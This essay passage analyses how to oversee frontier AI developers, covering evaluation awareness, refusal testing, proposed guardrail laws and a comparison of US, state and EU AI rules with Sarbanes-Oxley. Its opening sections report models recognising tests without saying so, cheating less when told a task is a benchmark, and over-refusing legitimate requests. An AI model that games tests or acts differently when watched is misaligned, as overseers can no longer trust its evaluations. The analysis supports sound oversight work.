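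The most awkward problem is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 72 percent and 11 percent for its predecessor. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the US level within a few months.

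Recognizing a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that it has already affected the results of tests of model behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a few days and concerned cheating, so it is weak evidence about refusals.

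Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models seem to have misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured whether they heeded warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, but the result suggests that an auditor can't correct a test score simply by subtracting a fixed amount.

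Suppose a model passes all 3,000 refusal tests but recognizes 80 percent of them as tests. If only the other 600 are good evidence about real use, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, or 5,000 failures in a million requests. Even this bound assumes that the 600 tests are typical of real requests.

Developers have not yet given auditors the information they would need to make a better correction. Anthropic's investigators found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did little to estimate whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

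Auditors could compare test results with refusals in the company's own logs, much as the OpenAI researchers did with anonymized records. They could also use AI agents to search for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI already does this, though the results depend on how much access and computing power the agents get, and don't show how often failures occur in real use. One confirmed failure would disprove a claim that a model always refuses, but no amount of searching could prove it, since models will, according to OpenAI, face "far more situations than we can ever test".

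### An outcome, a process or a ban

A law could require an outcome, for instance that a model give prohibited help in no more than one in 10,000 standard tests. This leaves developers free to find the best method, but encourages them to train for the test. It also encourages them to make models that refuse too much, since the law would penalize harmful answers but not needless refusals. Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably already tend to refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor in one set of tests, but also refused more legitimate requests.

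A law could instead require a process, such as testing every model before employees use it and again after each retraining. An auditor could easily check whether the tests took place. But a developer could follow every step and still have a bad safeguard, as Knight did with its reviews.

The easiest rule to enforce would be a ban on keeping a guardrail-free model without approval. An inspector can check whether such a model is on a company's servers, and the offense doesn't depend on predicting what the model might do. Every model goes through an early stage of training before it learns to refuse anything, so the law would have to allow for that. It could exempt unfinished models for a short, fixed period, as long as nobody used them for other work. It would also need a minimum test score, or a developer could keep a model that refused almost nothing and claim that it had guardrails.

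I would make the ban the core of the law and add the testing process to it. The law could then state the required outcome in general terms, as the market access rule does, with a duty to keep safeguards "reasonably designed" to refuse prohibited requests. An executive who secretly switched off a filter would break the law even if no harm followed, but an honest developer would not be liable for every wrong answer.

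### Prohibited help that resembles ordinary work

All these versions need to define what help is prohibited. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert secret loyalties. They also propose that AI systems at private companies should refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. They are unsure which rules would work best.

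The table applies these ideas to some invented requests from a chief executive.

| Request | Possible innocent explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a campaign against a bill to regulate AI | Lobbying is legal | Help and keep a log |
| Find weaknesses in a ministry's computer network | The ministry hired the company to test it | Help only after approvers have confirmed this with the ministry |
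| Plan how to replace the directors on the safety committee | Shareholders may choose new directors | Help, but alert the supervisor |
| Make the next model secretly obey me over its published rules | None that would require secrecy | Refuse |

Only the last request calls for an automatic refusal. The first two depend on facts outside the conversation, which approvers and log reviewers can check but the model often can't. The third is the hardest because a founder with a majority of the votes may have the right to replace the directors. In that case, a refusal would interfere in a dispute that company law has already settled. But replacing them could also be his first step toward removing every other safeguard.

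For research that could serve good or bad ends, Davidson and colleagues suggest either letting the model help by default and checking the log against the person's duties, or requiring several people to sign off first. They would apply stricter rules to projects that use a lot of computing power, because these are more likely to produce a powerful guardrail-free model or a secret loyalty that others can't detect.

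Someone will have to interpret the rules, however carefully a legislature writes them. If models follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If models defer completely to a committee, the committee could use them to seize power. If models interpret the text for themselves, they may accept a loophole that any sensible person would reject. Davidson and colleagues find no clean solution and recommend a very large effort to test strange and controversial cases in advance. A short list of prohibited acts would help because it leaves less to interpret.

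### Whether the state should decide what AI refuses

Critics could reasonably object that a government that can require refusals can also require the wrong ones. A president who feared protests might classify help with organizing a strike as help with an insurrection. Every frontier model would then refuse to help organize strikes, and a law meant to prevent a seizure of power would have made one easier.

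One reply is that developers already decide what their models refuse, sometimes without telling users. A comment in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quotes the first version of Anthropic's document on Claude Fable 5, which described safeguards that "will not be visible to the user" and that limit the model's help with building advanced AI. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists a revision two days after publication. This reply is only partly convincing, because a customer who dislikes one company's restrictions can try another company, but nobody could escape a law that covered all frontier developers.

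A better answer is to keep political content out of the mandate. The law could require models to refuse only acts against the safeguards themselves, such as planting a secret loyalty, disabling a log or bypassing an approval. Ordinary citizens don't need to do any of these, whatever their politics. The list of these acts should be public, bind officials as well as executives, and change only through new legislation.

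With such a narrow list, a chief executive could still get political strategy from a very capable model. Davidson and colleagues would reduce this advantage by making strategic capabilities public wherever possible. Where that is too risky, they would give people such as auditors, board members and legislators from several parties the same access as the chief executive.

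## What AI laws and agreements have taken from the model so far

Existing securities law almost certainly doesn't require AI safeguards, so it doesn't remove the need for a new statute. Section 404 covers controls over financial reporting, and a chief executive who switches off an AI model's refusals has not made the accounts less accurate. Several governments have written separate rules for AI developers since 2024, and the more recent ones borrow some mechanisms from accounting.

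### The SolarWinds case

The internal accounting controls that US law has required since 1977 might seem to protect a model's weights, because the weights are among a developer's assets. The SEC tried a similar argument in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major cyberattack, and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to Radical Compliance's *SEC Lawsuit Against SolarWinds Gutted*, the SEC reasoned that computer systems are an asset like any other, so a company that fails to keep attackers out of them lacks effective internal control.

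Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected this argument in July 2024. He held that accounting controls concern the integrity of a company's financial transactions, not cybersecurity, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) explains. He also dismissed the claims about sub-certifications Brown had signed for the executives who certified the company's filings, calling those claims "logically unsustainable", according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*.

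The only claims that survived were fraud claims about what SolarWinds had said publicly on its website about its security before the attack (Inside Privacy, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*). On November 20, 2025, the SEC asked the court to dismiss those too, with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again (Jones Day, *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims*, 2025).

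Because the SEC dropped the case, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. A legislature still shouldn't count on accounting rules to protect AI models. The claims that survived suggest a narrower use for securities law. A publicly traded developer that falsely told investors "no employee can copy our best model alone" might be liable for fraud, but one that had promised nothing would face a much lower risk of liability.

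### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The Paypers expects it to list as early as 2027 (*Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

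Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must now certify its annual and quarterly reports, which gives them a reason to find out about any AI accident large enough to matter to investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company's technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and the company is liable if such statements mislead investors.

The audit of controls will take longer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category exempt from the auditor's attestation. Anthropic is in this category because it is new to the market, not because it is small. Under the SEC's current rules, a newly listed company can leave out both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation until its second annual report, which for Anthropic would probably cover 2027. If the SEC adopts the five-year grace period it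 proposed in May, the auditor's opinion could come years later, and it would still cover only financial controls.

Google's parent company listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both have been subject to the Act for years. Yet in late 2026 the White House still had to ask them to hire an outside auditor to check the safety of their models. This is fairly strong evidence that a stock market listing alone does not lead companies to obtain attestation of their AI safeguards.

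Who controls a listed developer also matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which makes Anthropic safer than a company whose chief executive alone can replace the board. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Public investors also can't outvote the founders, which weakens Zhang's hope that shareholders will demand better safety controls.

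### The White House Accord

The closest imitation of section 404 so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems;
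- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord has counterparts to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's management assessment, auditor attestation and audit committee, but it lacks most of what gives those duties force in the Act. National Law Review points out that the Accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish what they find.

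The executives who signed the Accord promised to set up controls. Unlike executives who certify under section 302, they did not state that the controls exist, so prosecutors have no statement to prove false. If a signatory later falsely claimed in public to have kept its promise, investors might be able to sue over that claim, as in SolarWinds, but not over the broken promise.

The Accord also targets models that misbehave, not executives who misuse them. The board committee is the only part that could restrain a chief executive, and its value as a check depends on who chooses the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can choose them because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

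The companies have since agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to setting minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. This gap matters little if the standards turn out to be specific, but if each company writes its own, its auditor will have to accept whatever criteria the company chose.

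The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force created in early October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord leaves room for the report to recommend more: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Illinois requires an audit

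Illinois has gone furthest toward a legal equivalent of section 404(b). SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must address both the risks from models used only inside the company and the protection of unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties".

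An outside auditor then checks every year whether the developer has complied. Several of the rules would be familiar to an accountant:

- the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other;
- the auditor's pay may not depend on the result;
- the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, though the developer can insist that auditors read it on the premises and take no notes;
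- the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority;
- the lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

No executive has to sign anything comparable. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, but the penalties fall on the company, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By Zvi's revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes.

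The larger gap is that an auditor under SB 315 mostly checks a developer against its own framework, so a company that never promised multi-party authorization can pass without it. A founder who dislikes a safeguard can also have the framework rewritten. He must publish any material change and the reasons for it, but he has 30 days to do so, which is plenty of time to copy a model. The publication requirement is still better than a company policy that he could drop in private.

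The definitions leave out most of what a dishonest chief executive might do. As under California's SB 53, a cyberattack that an executive directs generally doesn't count toward catastrophic risk. Unauthorized copying of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company would not have to report an executive just for taking a copy home with one approval when two were required.

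SB 315 does help potential witnesses. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents may report any violation of the law to the state, including a failure to follow the framework. As in California, an officer accused in an internal report does not receive it. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would be the obvious place to require a certificate from the chief executive, since the law already makes the company write them.

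### California supervises auditors, and New York follows its older law

Illinois requires audits but does not license or inspect the auditors. According to Mondaq, California will regulate AI auditors under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, but those laws do not require any developer to be audited.

The first law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law to be registered from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months, a rule much like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's one-year ban on auditing a former colleague. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

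The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations, which must show the state their expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily a strict audit.

Illinois could obtain some supervision with little effort by accepting only auditors registered in California. That supervision would still fall well short of the PCAOB's. Mondaq describes a power to investigate alleged violations, but not the routine inspections of audit work that seem to have improved financial audits. An investigation would depend on a complaint, which the client of a lenient auditor has no reason to make.

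Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed nine days after the two laws, speeds up the work. It requires the state to publish criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to open the register of auditors that year. (Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline for the register.) It also asks a state agency to recommend, by November 16, 2026, whether to place verifiers permanently inside frontier developers and whether to require a government-verified "kill switch." Permanent verifiers could be a check on a chief executive because they might notice a disabled log the same day. The kill switch would be useful only if someone already knew of a reason to use it.

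California's older law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the three states' duties as closely aligned apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

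New York has an unusual advantage because its new office for overseeing AI developers belongs to the Department of Financial Services. The department's cybersecurity rule already requires the chief executives and security chiefs of banks and insurers to sign an annual statement on whether their companies comply. The RAISE Act does not require such a statement, but the department has experience administering the requirement.

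### The EU can order changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models offered on the European market. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum fine in Illinois.

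The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Its enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. None of the American state laws gives a supervisor similar power over a model.

Most large developers show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories normally have to use independent outside evaluators for their models. Their security measures must also address insider threats, which makes the code the nearest thing in force to a safeguard against a developer's own people. But its measures, such as background checks and limits on who can access the weights, are better suited to guarding against employees than against the head of the company.

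The Act could also fail to cover a model that a company keeps private. Its duties depend on a developer placing the model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, with some exceptions. A chief executive who kept the best model for himself might therefore have no obligations to the Commission regarding that model.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Its safety duties would bind developers that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models and would write voluntary standards (FedScoop, *Bipartisan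 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Even voluntary standards would help auditors, who now have no common criteria.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and the rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. The sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits among the bill's duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, the government would license the verifiers and could revoke a license if a verifier's work proved poor. The bill would combine Illinois's required audit with California's supervision of auditors.

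Neither proposal is law. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The dispute over state laws may decide whether the draft becomes law. Trahan's office said that, under the draft's three-year block on state rules for AI development, the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level. Groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, criticized the block, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. The change could make it harder or easier for an executive to misuse a model. A national audit with licensed verifiers would be stronger than the one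 in Illinois, but replacing three state attorneys general with one federal supervisor would leave fewer people who could act if the president protected the company.

That concern also applies to the existing federal review. In June 2026, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such a review is reasonable in principle but objects that officials have published no criteria, that developers have no clear way to appeal, and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret.

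### How the measures compare

The table sets these measures beside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose duties concern financial controls.

| Measure | Binding | Certified by an executive | Attested from outside | Published | Penalties | Auditors supervised | Covers internal use | Safeguards against the developer's own leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, at larger companies | Yes | Fines and prison | Yes, by the PCAOB | Not applicable | Certification, audit committee, ban on misleading auditors |
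| White House Accord | No | No | Promised | No duty | None | No | Partly, since it includes training | Board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, mainly from 2028 | No | Yes, every year | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | Yes | Reports from employees bypass an accused officer |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | No audit required | Yes | Reports from employees bypass an accused officer |
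| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | On auditors only | No | Voluntary | Details of registered auditors | Loss of registration | Yes, by registration | Depends on the audit | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No audit required | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act yes, code no | No | Usually, under the code | Summaries, where needed | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | No | Partly | General measures against insiders |
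| FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act | Not yet law | Unclear | Yes, by licensed verifiers | Yes | Verifiers can lose their licenses | Yes, by licensing | Unclear | Unclear |

Legislators have copied the audit, the part of the Act with the highest cost and the most disputed benefits. None of the measures in force includes personal certification, which costs little and applies directly to executives. One likely reason is that few chief executives would lobby for a requirement that could send them to prison. Independent audits, by contrast, already have the support of both large developers and safety advocates, as Representative Sam Liccardo observed in September.

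The last column is nearly empty for a different reason. The state laws define catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and base developers' duties on that definition. A legislature that wanted to require the three safeguards would have to add misuse of a model by its developer's leaders to the list of risks, and name the safeguards in the statute instead of leaving them to each developer's framework.

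### Whether audits can change what companies do

Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, doubts that outside testing is enough. She said in September that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a paper she co-wrote warns that companies could capture the system or use it to keep out smaller rivals. It adds that most industry proposals deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

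The record of section 404 supports her main point, since auditors cannot make a company fix a material weakness and some companies leave one unfixed for years. Financial audits still have some force because investors can sell their shares. Buyers of an AI model have less reason to care whether its developer requires two approvals before the chief executive can copy it.

Illinois law partly addresses the objection, since the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its framework and could use the audit report as evidence. But the lawsuit would lead to a fine, not an order to restore a missing safeguard. Fathom sees a similar gap in the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

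Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that companies can be trusted to take the lead. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety "is how trust is earned", which suggests a commercial motive for keeping the commitments. Even the signatories disagreed, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling the Accord only "a start".

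A better argument for the Accord is speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have auditors a year before the first audit duty in Illinois takes effect. They can also change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law, and they know more about their systems than regulators do. National Law Review accepts that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, but concludes that the law could require effective controls and independent tests and leave the technical details to companies and evaluators. Congress took roughly that approach in 2002.

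*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed proposal for attaching consequences to auditors' findings. It would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whether or not they sell anything. The government would set minimum standards that could become stricter but not looser, so a developer could no longer pass an audit by weakening its own policy. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its framework.

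Government examiners would do all the checking at first, the way Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over some of the work later, under supervision modelled on the PCAOB's. The government would eventually assign one verifier for each type of risk, and the developer would choose another. In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or internal use of a model. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

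This would answer most of Bogen's objection, but the blueprint's five areas of risk don't include a seizure of power by a developer's leaders. The blueprint also lets only the government impose binding consequences, which would be little help if the officials in charge sided with the chief executive.
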